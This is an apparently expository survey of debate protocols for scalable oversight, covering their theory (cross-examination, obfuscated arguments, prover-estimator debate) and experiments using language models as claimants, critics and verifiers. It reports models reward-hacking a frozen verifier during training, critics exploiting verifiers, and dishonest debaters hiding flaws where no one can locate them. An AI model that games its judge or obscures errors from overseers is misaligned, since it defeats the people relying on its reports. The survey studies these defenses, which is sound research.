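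The proof assumes that every combination of values is possible. Suppose instead the verifier knows that exactly one of the sixteen modules is faulty, and the question is whether it is among the first eight. A selector can prove either answer by showing the faulty module, so both certificates have size 1 and their product is 1, but a verifier on its own may need eight inspections. Prior knowledge can therefore let a well-informed selector save more inspections than the inequality would allow.

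### Why a complete certificate needs no critic

When the query budget is large enough for a certificate, the selector's motives don't matter. A false claim has no certificate, so no claimant can produce one from genuine evidence, however long it searches. If the verifier can recognise certificates, the claimant can show one for every true claim, and the protocol is perfectly complete and sound without a critic, which would only use up queries.

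Below that size, the evidence also fits some case in which the claim is false. The verifier can still judge how likely such a case is, but its answer depends on its prior probabilities and on how someone chose the evidence. If fifteen modules drawn at random all work, the probability of "no fault" rises to 94%. If the claimant picked the fifteen, it stays at 50%, because a claimant hiding a fault would leave out the faulty module. Seeing that the sixteenth module also works then raises the probability from 50% to 100%.

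Four cells of an image rarely form a certificate, so the evidence-only debates between image selectors could make a right answer more likely but could not prove that an answer was right.

### A million bits and one error

Some claims have no short certificate, whether they are true or false. One example is the claim that a million fair, independent bits contain an odd number of ones, which is a claim about their *parity*. Changing any bit changes the answer, so a certificate must include all of them. Reading four bits, or even 999,999, gives no information about the parity. Adding a second, opposed selector doesn't help if both can only reveal bits.

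The problem becomes manageable if the claimant writes a running tally, recording after each bit whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. If the final answer is wrong, the tally has a first wrong entry, which doesn't follow from the correct entry before it and the next bit. The critic names that entry's position, and the verifier reads the two entries and the bit between them. A correct tally contains no such error for a critic to point to.

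The tally turns parity into a larger version of the module problem. The claim is now that none of a million entries is faulty, and one faulty entry refutes it. The critic is still essential, because a verifier checking four entries at random would have only a four-in-a-million chance of finding a single error.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) call this method *cross-examination*. They define the *debate query complexity* of a function, DQC(f), as the smallest number of bits the verifier must read to reach the right verdict whenever the honest side plays well. The count includes bits of the case and bits that either side has written. For the parity of a million bits, naming a position takes 20 bits and checking it takes three more, for a total of 23.

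### The proof for any circuit

The same method works for any function that a circuit can compute. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which calculates one bit from two others. If the circuit has s gates, then

DQC(f) ≤ log₂(s) + 3

The proof is a protocol for the claim that f(x) = 0. The opposite claim works the same way with the output reversed.

1. The claimant writes down the value of every gate.
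2. The critic names one gate.
3. The verifier reads the gate's number, which takes log₂(s) bits. It then reads the claimant's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs.
4. The verifier rejects the claim if the gate's value does not follow from its inputs, or if the gate is the last one and its value is 1. Otherwise it accepts.

If the claim is true, the claimant writes the true values. Every gate's value then follows from its inputs and the last one is 0, so the critic cannot win. If the claim is false, the true value of the last gate is 1. If the claimant writes 1 there, the critic points to that gate. If the claimant writes 0, at least one value is wrong, and the critic points to the first wrong one. Its inputs are correct, so it does not follow from them.

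The parity circuit has 999,999 gates, each of which determines whether two bits differ. If the circuit may use only AND gates, OR gates and negation, it needs about three times as many gates, and the number of queries rises from 23 to 25. A circuit with a billion gates would need 33 queries, since making a computation a thousand times longer adds only about ten.

The verifier saves reading time here because the claimant writes so much. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also analyse a protocol that needs far less writing, in which the number of queries grows with the circuit's depth (the number of gates on its longest path). For parity, the claimant says which half of the bits contains an odd number of ones and which contains an even number, and the critic says which of these two statements is false. They then split the disputed half and repeat the exchange. After 20 rounds they disagree about a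 single bit, which the verifier looks up. The verifier reads 41 bits instead of 23, but the two sides write only 40 bits instead of a million.

### How much can debate decide?

Irving and colleagues had already asked in 2018 which problems a debate could settle if the players had unlimited computing power. Let H be a judge that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time is at most some fixed power of the length of the question q. A judge that checks a single claimant's answer can handle problems of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) accepts". This is the class NP. A critic's reply adds "for every y", and a longer debate continues the alternation:

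∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …)

With optimal play and polynomially many turns, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. In one of Irving and colleagues' examples, the claimant states how many primes there are below 2ⁿ and how many of them are in the lower half of the range, which fixes its count for the upper half. The critic says which half's count is wrong, and the two debaters repeat the process on that half. After n rounds the dispute concerns a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. For n = 100, the judge does some arithmetic and one primality test, although no computer could examine every number in the range.

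Brown-Cohen and colleagues' main theorem shows that the judge need not read such a debate in full:

PSPACE/poly = { f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n) }

The suffix "/poly" allows a polynomial amount of advice that depends only on the length of the input. In the proof of one direction, the players hold their ordinary debate, and the claimant then writes out every step the judge would take to reach a verdict. The critic points to an error, and the verifier checks that one step. In the other direction, a verifier that makes only a constant multiple of log n queries can look at only polynomially many positions across all its possible runs. The players can therefore omit the rest of the debate, and a table of polynomial size can store the verifier's entire decision rule.

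The number of queries can't fall much below this level. A verifier starts at one fixed position and can go to at most two positions next, then four, so with ℓ queries there are at most 2^ℓ − 1 positions it could read. If the answer depends on all n bits, those positions must include all n, so ℓ must exceed log₂ n. The parity of a million bits therefore needs at least 20 queries, and 23 are enough. Letting the verifier choose at random and err one time in three could lower the minimum only to 17.

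By this stricter count, inspecting the one module that the critic picks out of sixteen takes five queries, because the verifier first reads four bits to learn which module to inspect, and no protocol can do it in four. A person would probably find reading a module's number much less work than inspecting the module, so query complexity in bits is only a rough measure of human effort.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also show why it would be hard to find an efficiently computable function that needs many more queries. Proving that such a function needs at least log₂ n + 6 queries would imply that any circuit computing it has at least 8n gates. When their paper appeared, the best proven lower bound for an explicit function was about 5n gates.

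### One pixel of a cat

Irving and colleagues describe a game for people that is close to cross-examination. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge can't see. One argues that it shows a cat, and the other argues that it shows a dog. They may say anything and draw rectangles to show where things are, but each may reveal only one pixel per game.

One pixel is enough because a debater who lies about any pixel risks losing. If Alice misstates a pixel's colour, Bob can reveal that pixel and win, so the judge can treat her statement as true without seeing the pixel if he doesn't challenge it. Suppose Alice says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye, and Bob falsely says it is a blade of grass in front of a dog. Alice replies that grass would continue above or below the rectangle. Bob then has to invent more details, and eventually one of them conflicts with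 a pixel that Alice can reveal. Irving and colleagues played the game informally and found lying extremely difficult, but they left formal experiments to others.

The players' statements take the place of the written gate values, and the revealed pixel is the one step that the judge checks. The circuit version has an advantage because it fixes every step from the input to the answer beforehand. With a photograph, two people can agree about every pixel and still disagree about whether a thin pale line is a whisker. No single pixel will settle that disagreement, so the judge needs some knowledge of what cats look like.

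### What the proof takes for granted

Cross-examination requires a function that everyone knows in advance. The circuit specifies what each gate should do, so errors are exactly defined. Nobody has a circuit that defines whether a contract is good. An image classifier is a circuit, but cross-examining its calculations would prove only that it outputs "cat", not that the photograph shows one.

The verifier also has to judge the last step correctly. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in which one side says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. The players can narrow the dispute to one inference, but that inference may still involve concepts the judge has never encountered. Rare errors are also more dangerous when the verifier checks only a few steps. If it would wrongly reject one valid step in 100,000, a correct argument with a million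 steps contains about ten that it would reject, and a dishonest critic needs to find only one. As with the frozen image verifier, a low average error rate gives little protection against someone who can search for the errors.

If the steps are exact, the verifier can be very simple. *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* (Gezer, 2026) studies a verifier with a fixed amount of memory, however long the input. The verifier simulates a machine that reads the input with several heads at once, and relies on the claimant to report what each head reads. It secretly follows one head and compares the claimant's reports for that head with the input. For a machine with four heads, 35 rounds and 70 coin tosses reduce the error to at most 1%. The verifier reads the whole debate, so it saves memory rather than queries, but like a random inspection, it benefits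 from the claimant being unable to predict what it will check.

The most serious assumption is that the players have unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) gives a protocol in which the side with the correct answer needs little more computation than solving the problem takes. The protocol also allows steps that only a person can judge, and the number of such judgements the verifier needs provably stays constant as the problem grows. For example, a person giving feedback on a whole contract might read the same small number of sentences whether the contract has ten pages or a thousand. The logarithmic lower bound still applies to the bits the verifier reads, since the constant covers only questions to people.

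This protocol requires the claimant to write out the full argument in steps that a person could judge. For a large piece of software, that means documenting how and why every part works. An AI system may reach its answer through much shorter reasoning that no person can follow, and the full argument in steps a person could judge could be too long to write.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Recursive debate avoids writing everything down. The claimant divides its claim into a few subclaims, the critic disputes one, and the claimant divides that one in turn. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dispute over a large change to a program. The critic says that one function returns the wrong value, then that a step in that function misuses a library. In the end, a person only has to check which version of the library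 is installed.

The critic must be able to tell which subclaim is false, and a dishonest claimant can make this infeasible. Suppose x is the product of two very large primes and the claimant says that x is prime. The claimant divides the numbers between 1 and x into intervals and says that none contains a factor of x. The critic can use an efficient test to determine that x is not prime, but the test does not reveal a factor. To choose the right interval in every round, the critic would have to factor x, which is believed to be infeasible for numbers of this size.

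This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Both sides know that the argument contains a flaw, but neither can find it. The verifier can't side with a critic who says "one of these steps is wrong, but I don't know which", because a dishonest critic could say the same about a correct argument. The problem also arises outside number theory. Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that when people debated physics problems, a dishonest debater could often build an argument whose error an equally capable opponent could not locate.

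The parity tally is not vulnerable to obfuscation, which requires subclaims that the critic can't check for itself. Each entry is easy to calculate, so the critic can recompute the tally and find the first mistake.

### Putting a probability on each subclaim

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose *prover-estimator debate*, in which the critic no longer has to find the flaw. The claimant divides its claim into q subclaims, and the critic gives the probability that each is true. The claimant then picks a subclaim for the next round and says whether the critic's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. The claimant gains in proportion to the critic's error if it has the direction right, and loses if it has the direction wrong. In the early rounds, the rules measure this error by whether the critic's probabilities are consistent from one round to the next. In the last round, the rules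 compare the critic's probabilities with a human judgement.

Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which. The critic gives each a 0.1 probability of being false. Whichever the claimant picks is probably true, so the critic is off by only 0.1. If the claimant hides the flaw in the same way one level down, the critic is off by about 0.01. The claimant can't locate the flaw either, so it can't exploit it.

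A cautious critic could use the same tactic against a correct argument, by doubting every subclaim a little. The protocol therefore works only for arguments whose conclusions hold up under small doubts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument *ρ-stable* if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρε when each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, for every ε and any correlation between the errors.

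They illustrate this with a review of studies on a drug. If 40 of 60 studies find that the drug works, ten of those 40 would have to be wrong to eliminate the majority. If the ten are chosen at random, each favourable study is wrong with probability 1/4 and the majority is always eliminated, so ρ is 4. An argument in which all 60 steps must hold is much more fragile. If one step chosen at random is wrong, each step is wrong with probability 1/60 and the conclusion always fails, so ρ is 60.

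For an argument with d levels of subclaims, the main theorem has two parts:

- **Completeness:** a claimant that can answer every subclaim and has a stable argument earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the critic does.
- **Soundness:** for any claimant, some critic with moderately more computing power holds its average payoff to at most (the share of questions it answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η, where η is a small error that the designer chooses.

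Honest claimants succeed because the stakes grow by a factor of ρ in each round. A dishonest critic can win early rounds, but its probabilities are eventually checked against a human judgement, and the claimant can then win back more than it has lost. The soundness result does not require stability. If a true claim has only fragile arguments, the protocol rejects it, which is the safer error.

The guarantee can be weak in practice. Suppose a claimant repeatedly halves a calculation of about a million steps, claiming each time that both halves are correct. Then ρ is 2 and d is 20, and the honest claimant's guaranteed payoff is about one two-millionth. The critic's computation also grows with 2^(3q), which is 64 when each level has two subclaims and about a billion when it has ten. The July 2026 version of the theorem corrects an earlier one, which defined stability using conditional probabilities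 and had an error in its proof.

The soundness guarantee is also an average over questions, and the critic that achieves it must adapt to the particular claimant. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) improves on both points with a protocol in which honesty is each player's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does. It also proves that a protocol that can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers needs on the order of ρᵈ queries to have a reasonable chance of finding a flawed subclaim.

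For the halved calculation, ρᵈ is about a million, so the protocol saves nothing over checking every step. An argument with two levels, each as robust as the drug review, has 60 × 60 = 3,600 basic subclaims, but ρᵈ is 16. Robust arguments therefore allow large savings, while long chains of reasoning may not. The paper concludes that further progress requires protocols that use information about how human judgement works, beyond the answers people give.

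### Making errors easier to find without a critic

Chen and colleagues object that debate assumes two equally able models, at least one of which is truthful. They propose an interactive proof with a single claimant instead. Older results show that a verifier with a tiny query budget does not always need a critic. According to the PCP theorem, proved in the 1990s, a claimant can write a proof of any NP statement in a redundant form that the verifier can check by reading a constant number of randomly chosen bits. If the statement is false, a fixed fraction of the possible checks fail, however the claimant writes the proof.

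Spreading errors across the sixteen modules would make them easier to catch. If a false claim meant that eight modules were faulty instead of one, four random inspections would miss all eight only 3.8% of the time, and the verifier's accuracy would rise from 62.5% to 98% without a critic. Writing a proof so that errors spread this way normally requires an exact description of every step, which human judgement does not provide. Chen and colleagues extend efficient single-claimant proofs to computations that can consult an outside source such as a human judge.

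## Language models judging debates with few checks

Cross-examination guarantees the right verdict only if the verifier judges the last step correctly. Language models often misjudge such steps, so experiments that use them as verifiers test how much a debate helps a verifier that makes mistakes and can check little or nothing itself.

### From hidden stories to visible problems

In the first experiments, the claimant and the critic could read a story that the verifier could not. Michael and colleagues ran this setup with people in 2023, and teams led by Akbir Khan and Zachary Kenton ran it with language models in 2024. Zhang and colleagues note that verifiers in these studies were less accurate under consultancy than under debate, and that many of the human verifiers' mistakes arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

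Khan and co-authors also found that more persuasive models made the verifier more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael points out that their verifier was too easy to exploit because it accepted the consultant's answer about 90% of the time. The consultant argued for the wrong answer half of the time, so such a verifier could be right in at most 60% of cases, even if it rejected only false claims. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), a follow-up led by Samuel Arnesen, used a better-calibrated verifier. Training models to win debates raised verifier accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training consultants brought no such gain.

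Debate's advantage shrank when the verifier could read the source itself. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) take this as a sign that some of the earlier gains came from giving the verifier evidence rather than from helping it check an answer. Their own experiments isolate debate's effect on checking.

### A second opinion on a visible answer

The claimant solves a problem. The critic reads the solution, decides whether it agrees, and explains why. Both then make further speeches, and the verifier labels the solution right or wrong. The verifier sees the whole problem and solution, so it has all the evidence, but it may not be able to work through it reliably.

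Elasky and colleagues compared this debate with three other formats. In *opening-only debate*, the verifier reads the solution and the critic's first statement, with no rebuttals. In *open consultancy*, the claimant defends its solution without a critic. In the third format, the verifier reads only the solution. The claimant always chooses its own answer, so in consultancy it no longer has to defend a false answer assigned to it.

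A large model played both claimant and critic, and a weaker model from the same family was the verifier. The gap in ability between the two varied widely. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few example grids, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% by itself and Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5%. On programming-contest problems, Qwen3.5-122B solved 73.7% and Qwen3.5-35B solved 65.2%. The June 2026 version of the study added competition mathematics, making eight combinations of models and task.

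Most solutions were right, so a verifier that accepted everything would look fairly accurate. The study therefore uses *macro-F1*, which gives the labels "right" and "wrong" equal weight:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For each label, P is how often the verifier is correct when it assigns that label, and R is how often it assigns the label when it should. Macro-F1 is the average of the two labels' F1 scores. A verifier that accepted every solution from Claude Opus 4.6 would have an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378, because its F1 for wrong solutions would be zero.

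| Task | Claimant and critic / verifier | Debate | Opening-only debate | Consultancy | Solution only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.896 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.761 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.690 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
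| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.833 | 0.846 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.752 | 0.741 | 0.729 |

Debate clearly beat consultancy in five of the eight rows. The exceptions were the smaller Qwen pair on both of its tasks and gpt-oss on code.

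Consultancy is a weak baseline in mathematics, however. All three verifiers did worse after reading the claimant's defence than after reading the bare solution, because hearing one side made them agree too readily. For gpt-oss, adding the critic only brought the score back to about the level of the bare solution (0.746 for debate, 0.750 for the solution alone). For the larger Qwen pair, debate was 15.5 points ahead of consultancy but only 4.9 points ahead of the bare solution. If the verifier is free to ignore the claimant's defence, debate should therefore be compared with the bare solution, shown in the last column.

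Rebuttals made no measurable difference on the pairs where debate helped. In the May version of the study, Elasky and colleagues found that full and opening-only debates on those pairs led to the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. Leaving out the rebuttals roughly halved the price of an Opus debate, from $1.55 to $0.76 per puzzle.

### Fewer false acceptances

Compared with consultancy, the critic mainly stopped verifiers from accepting wrong solutions. Elasky and colleagues report each kind of error as a share of all verdicts. Calculated from these figures, the error rates below show the share of wrong solutions that verifiers accepted and the share of right solutions they rejected, for the three pairs that gained in the May version.

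| Pair | Format | Wrong solutions accepted | Right solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, logic | Solution only | 36% | 17% |
| Gemini, logic | Consultancy | 49% | 1% |
| Gemini, logic | Debate | 22% | 0% |
| Opus, logic | Solution only | 40% | 35% |
| Opus, logic | Consultancy | 70% | 4% |
| Opus, logic | Debate | 47% | 1% |
| Larger Qwen, code | Solution only | 65% | 6% |
| Larger Qwen, code | Consultancy | 61% | 5% |
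| Larger Qwen, code | Debate | 33% | 5% |

Completeness is close to perfect in every debate, but soundness is poor. The Opus verifier accepted nearly half of the wrong solutions, slightly more than when it read the solution alone. Debate still helped because the verifier stopped rejecting correct solutions to puzzles it could not solve itself.

The critic's ability limits how much debate can help. The Opus critic endorsed about half of the wrong solutions, and the Gemini critic endorsed 22%. On the pairs where debate helped, the verifier's macro-F1 ended up within 3 points of the critic's.

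### When the verifier summarises instead of checking

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it is better than the unaided verifier at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and if the verifier checks the critic's statement instead of summarising it as testimony. On code, the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its verifier, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better.

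Claude Opus read the verifiers' explanations and recorded whether each verifier had done any checking of its own, such as tracing the program on an input. Among correct verdicts, the verifiers that gained from debate had done such work 78% to 100% of the time, whatever the format. For gpt-oss, the rate fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate, and for the smaller Qwen pair from 67% to 53%. Nobody compared these labels with human ones. Because both conditions failed on the same two pairs, the experiments can't show which one matters more.

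In one of their examples, a critic's point led the verifier to a useful check. A program had to build a tree of n nodes whose subtree sizes added up to a requested total. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the program rejected only totals below n. A verifier that saw only the solution reran the supplied examples and one trivial case, then accepted it. After the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the verifier tried three nodes with a requested total of 3. The program returned a tree whose subtree sizes added up to 5, so the verifier rejected the solution.

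In another example, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when n = 0. The gpt-oss verifier drew up a table of test values in which the program had a special rule for n = 0. The program had no such rule, but the verifier accepted the program with a stated confidence of 99%. Running the program once with n = 0 would have shown the failure. The critic had named one exact step, as cross-examination requires, but the verifier had no reliable way to check it.

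Even verifiers that check seem to rely heavily on the critic. In the June version of Elasky and colleagues' study, the verifier in the larger Qwen pair checked in nearly all the reviewed verdicts on code. Yet its recall (the R in the F1 formula) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop may reflect harder problems, where critics make most of their mistakes. But the researchers suspect that much of debate's benefit comes from the critic's superior judgement, with the verifier "likely just rubber stamping". Models from the same family may also share blind spots, and the study had no pairs from different families.

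A better verifier gains less from debate. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B verifier with the 122B model on code, consultancy's score rose from 0.692 to 0.805 while debate's barely changed, so debate's lead fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. Giving the original verifier a simpler prompt cut the lead to 7.3 points. With both changes, the lead was 1.9 points, which could be due to chance. However, adding a second independent consultant did not significantly improve the larger Qwen pair's results, so the critic contributed more than extra computation.

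### Julian Michael's objections

Michael, who led the 2023 study with human participants, questioned both the measure and the protocol in a comment on the work.

A verifier can get a higher macro-F1 merely by accepting solutions less often. If half of the solutions are right, a verifier that accepts half of them at random has a macro-F1 of 0.50, while one that accepts nine in ten at random has 0.40. Consultancy makes verifiers accept more often, so this effect could explain some of debate's lead.

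Elasky and colleagues accepted the point and calculated the size of the effect for the larger Qwen pair on code. A verifier guessing at random would score 0.498 if it accepted as often as the debate verifier did, and 0.487 if it accepted as often as the consultancy verifier. The difference of 0.011 explains little of the 0.14 lead. They also used *Youden's J*, which is zero for random guessing at any acceptance rate:

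J = share of right solutions accepted + share of wrong solutions rejected − 1

J was significantly higher under debate in all five rows where macro-F1 had improved. *Balanced accuracy*, the average of the same two shares, equals (J + 1)/2. The next table gives debate's lead over consultancy in percentage points on each measure.

| Task and pair | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
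| Logic, Gemini | +14.0 | +14.0 | +10.8 |
| Logic, Opus | +15.8 | +13.1 | +10.9 |
| Mathematics, larger Qwen | +15.5 | +6.3 | +2.5 |
| Mathematics, gpt-oss | +6.4 | +5.8 | +5.0 |
| Mathematics, smaller Qwen | +3.4 | +2.3 | +1.5 |
| Code, larger Qwen | +14.1 | +14.3 | +7.6 |
| Code, gpt-oss | +1.4 | +1.1 | +1.3 |
| Code, smaller Qwen | −0.2 | −0.7 | +0.6 |

The reply is convincing about which pairs improved. But macro-F1 made the larger Qwen pair's modest gain in mathematics look like one of the largest in the study, so Michael was right to ask for the other figures.

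Michael's other objection is harder to answer. The critic is free to agree with the claimant and is not rewarded for making the verifier doubt, so he called the protocol "a scaffolded grader" and argued that research on scalable oversight needs to test truly opposed models. This critic is indeed more like Merlin, who gains when the verifier is right, than like the critic in a debate. The experiments measure how much an honest second opinion helps, but not what happens when either side is trying to win.

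Elasky and colleagues agree that their debate is not adversarial and plan to train models under both adversarial and cooperative rewards. In their cooperative scheme, the two models are rewarded or penalised when they disagree, and both are penalised if they agree on a wrong answer. That last penalty requires someone who knows the right answer, which is what Irving and colleagues wanted debate to avoid.

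### Training the critic to win

In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues reported an adversarial test in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model as both claimant and critic on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen verifier. The verifier judged each solution eight times. The claimant's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic received the remaining share. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results, not to train the model.

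Without a critic, the claimant learned to exploit the verifier's errors, so its reward kept rising while its answers got worse. With a critic, the verifier's judgement stayed reliable for much longer. Claim accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers. The difference between the peaks with and without a critic is small, but debate also kept accuracy near its peak as training continued. This is valuable when there are no correct answers to show when training should stop. A critic protected the frozen image verifier in much the same way.

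The experiment also suggests that training might make a cooperative critic adversarial. Kenton and colleagues told some critics to confirm correct solutions and object only to real flaws, and told others to make the strongest case against the claimant. After training, both kinds behaved in the same adversarial way, because the reward outweighed the instructions.

Critics can also exploit the verifier. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic soon won almost every case, so Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. They think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the verifier unless designers restrict them. However, a word limit may leave a critic too little space to explain a subtle error.

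Rebuttals, in which the claimant answers the critic, helped the verifier only when it was weakened. When the researchers switched off its reasoning and limited its response to fewer than fifty words, rebuttals raised claim accuracy almost to that of the normal verifier without them. Rebuttals may therefore be worth their share of the budget mainly when the verifier can't judge the critic's objection by itself.

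### People and models as verifiers

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, gave similar debates to human and language-model verifiers. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, with no privileged source to quote from. The verifiers chose an answer before and after the debate, and the researchers arranged for about half of the people to start with a false general belief about the topic.

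People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. After a consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance. The debate group had more room to improve because it started ten points lower, but it also finished nine points higher than the consultancy group.

The models' results were mixed. Without instructions to hold a particular belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% after debate, a drop that was not quite statistically significant, and from 84.4% to 76.6% after consultancy. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after debate. A verifier that already knows most of the answers can therefore become less accurate after listening to two persuasive speakers.

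The human verifiers were more accurate when they were more confident. Carro and colleagues found that people who had read a debate were right in 61.3% of their verdicts overall, and in 74.0% of those they gave with a stated confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Someone with only a few checks for many cases could therefore check the less confident verdicts first.

### Debaters that can see and a verifier that cannot

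A verifier without access to the evidence can only compare the two sides' accounts of it. Adhikari and Lapata (2025), in *Debating for Better Reasoning*, studied this setting using questions about pictures. Two models that could see the picture answered each question. Only when their answers differed did they debate, for two rounds, each defending the answer it had given. A text-only model chose an answer after reading their arguments and each side's description of the picture.

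The table shows accuracy on these disputed questions, in percent. The last column is the model's own accuracy, and the others are the verifier's.

| Model with sight | Debate | Consultancy | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-O | 59.3 | 46.5 | 30.7 |
| Molmo-D | 58.7 | 51.7 | 37.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 58.6 | 55.3 | 45.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 60.5 | 59.9 | 55.0 |

Debate was always the most accurate, but its lead over consultancy shrank from 12.8 points for the weakest model to 0.6 for the strongest. In consultancy, all the models except Qwen2.5-VL convinced the verifier much more often than they were right.

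Two features of the design make the result less relevant to a weak verifier. The verifier was weaker than the debaters only in that it could not see the picture. It had 32 billion parameters and they had 7 billion each, so it may have reasoned better than they did. It also received two descriptions of the picture in debate and one in consultancy, so some of debate's lead may come from the second description rather than from the debaters opposing each other.

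Unlike the judge in the cat-and-dog game, the blind verifier can't look at even one pixel. It can notice when a debater contradicts itself, but it can't check a consistent false description against the image. Adhikari and Lapata suggest giving the verifier partial access to the image in future work.

### A few questions to an oracle

*Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* tested a language-model verifier with small query budgets of different sizes. The experiment used page-length descriptions of three fictional worlds and 106 questions whose answers required combining several facts. The debaters were two copies of Llama 3.3 70B that could read the descriptions. One defended the correct answer and the other defended a plausible wrong one.

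The verifier read three rounds of debate but never saw the description. It could choose a statement from the debate and ask an *oracle* whether the description supported it. The oracle, another copy of Llama 3.3 70B, had the description and answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The verifier could therefore check only statements the debaters had made.

| Questions allowed | Verifier accuracy, 70B model | Verifier accuracy, 8B model |
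|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.1% | 81.4% |
| 1 | 91.2% | 78.6% |
| 2 | 90.6% | 73.9% |
| 5 | 94.7% | 77.0% |
| 20 | 100% | Not tested |

Each figure except the last is based on 318 debates, three per question. Both verifiers did worst with two questions. The larger one then recovered, but the smaller one was still below its starting level with five. The 20-question figure is based on only 39 debates. A verifier with the original error rate of 1.9% would get all 39 right almost half the time, so the result doesn't show that 20 questions are better than none.

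A verifier that interprets answers correctly should not lose accuracy on average by asking questions, because it can always ignore uninformative answers. The post examines debates that the verifier judged correctly without questions but incorrectly with them, and identifies two main causes.

Misleading answers from the oracle caused about 60% of the larger verifier's new mistakes. In these cases the evidence was faulty, unlike in the image experiments. In one debate, the verifier asked whether the text stated that a party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text confirmed the payment but did not mention whether there had been a dispute. The oracle should have answered "not addressed" but answered "no", which made the honest debater look wrong.

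The verifier also gave such answers too much weight. Suppose it assigns a 98% probability to the honest side being right and queries the oracle about a statement that is true only if that side is right. Suppose also that the oracle returns "no" for 90% of false statements and 10% of true ones. A "no" should then lower the probability to 84%, which is not enough to change the verdict.

The smaller verifier's new mistakes had a different main cause. In about 80% of them, it checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, received a correct "yes", and then judged in that debater's favor. Such a statement would be true whichever side was right, so confirming it gives no information about the claim.

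The oracle's errors may be specific to this design, and the post suggests testing a better oracle. Irrelevant confirmations are a more general risk, because even a perfect oracle would have answered "yes" to the same questions. Before each query, the verifier could work out its verdict for each possible answer. If the verdict would be the same either way, and the answer would not help it choose a later question, it should skip the query.

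## Buying evidence about a language model's claim

A verifier that can ask an oracle only one or two questions needs to estimate how useful each answer would be. Active feature acquisition provides a way to do this, but it normally works from a fixed list of features and learns its probabilities from complete, labelled cases. A verifier checking a language model's claim may instead open a document passage, enlarge part of an image, run a program or question a person. The formula for information gain stays the same, but nobody can list every possible query in advance, some queries use much more of the budget than others, and a reply may be wrong or ambiguous. There are often no such cases to learn from either, so the probabilities have to come from a language model.

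### Choosing questions by information gain

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, tested this on the game 20 Questions, in which a player identifies a hidden person or thing by asking yes-or-no questions. Before each question, the language model goes through four steps:

1. It lists possible answers, discards those that contradict the replies so far, and gives the rest equal probability.
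2. It proposes several questions that would divide the list.
3. For each question, it estimates how likely each reply would be if each possible answer were the true one.
4. It asks the question with the highest information gain and records the reply.

The score is

gain = H(reply) − average of H(reply | possible answer)

This equals the expected fall in uncertainty about the hidden answer, because mutual information is symmetric. The reversed form suits a language model because the model only has to give probabilities for "yes" and "no", not for every person who might be the answer.

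In an illustration from Choudhury and colleagues, the hidden person is a man born in the twentieth century. The reply to "Is this person European?" has an entropy of 0.97 bits, which falls to 0.17 once the person is known, so the gain is 0.80 bits. The reply to a question about whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal is almost as uncertain, at 0.89 bits. But the model could hardly predict that reply even given his identity, so the gain is only 0.01 bits.

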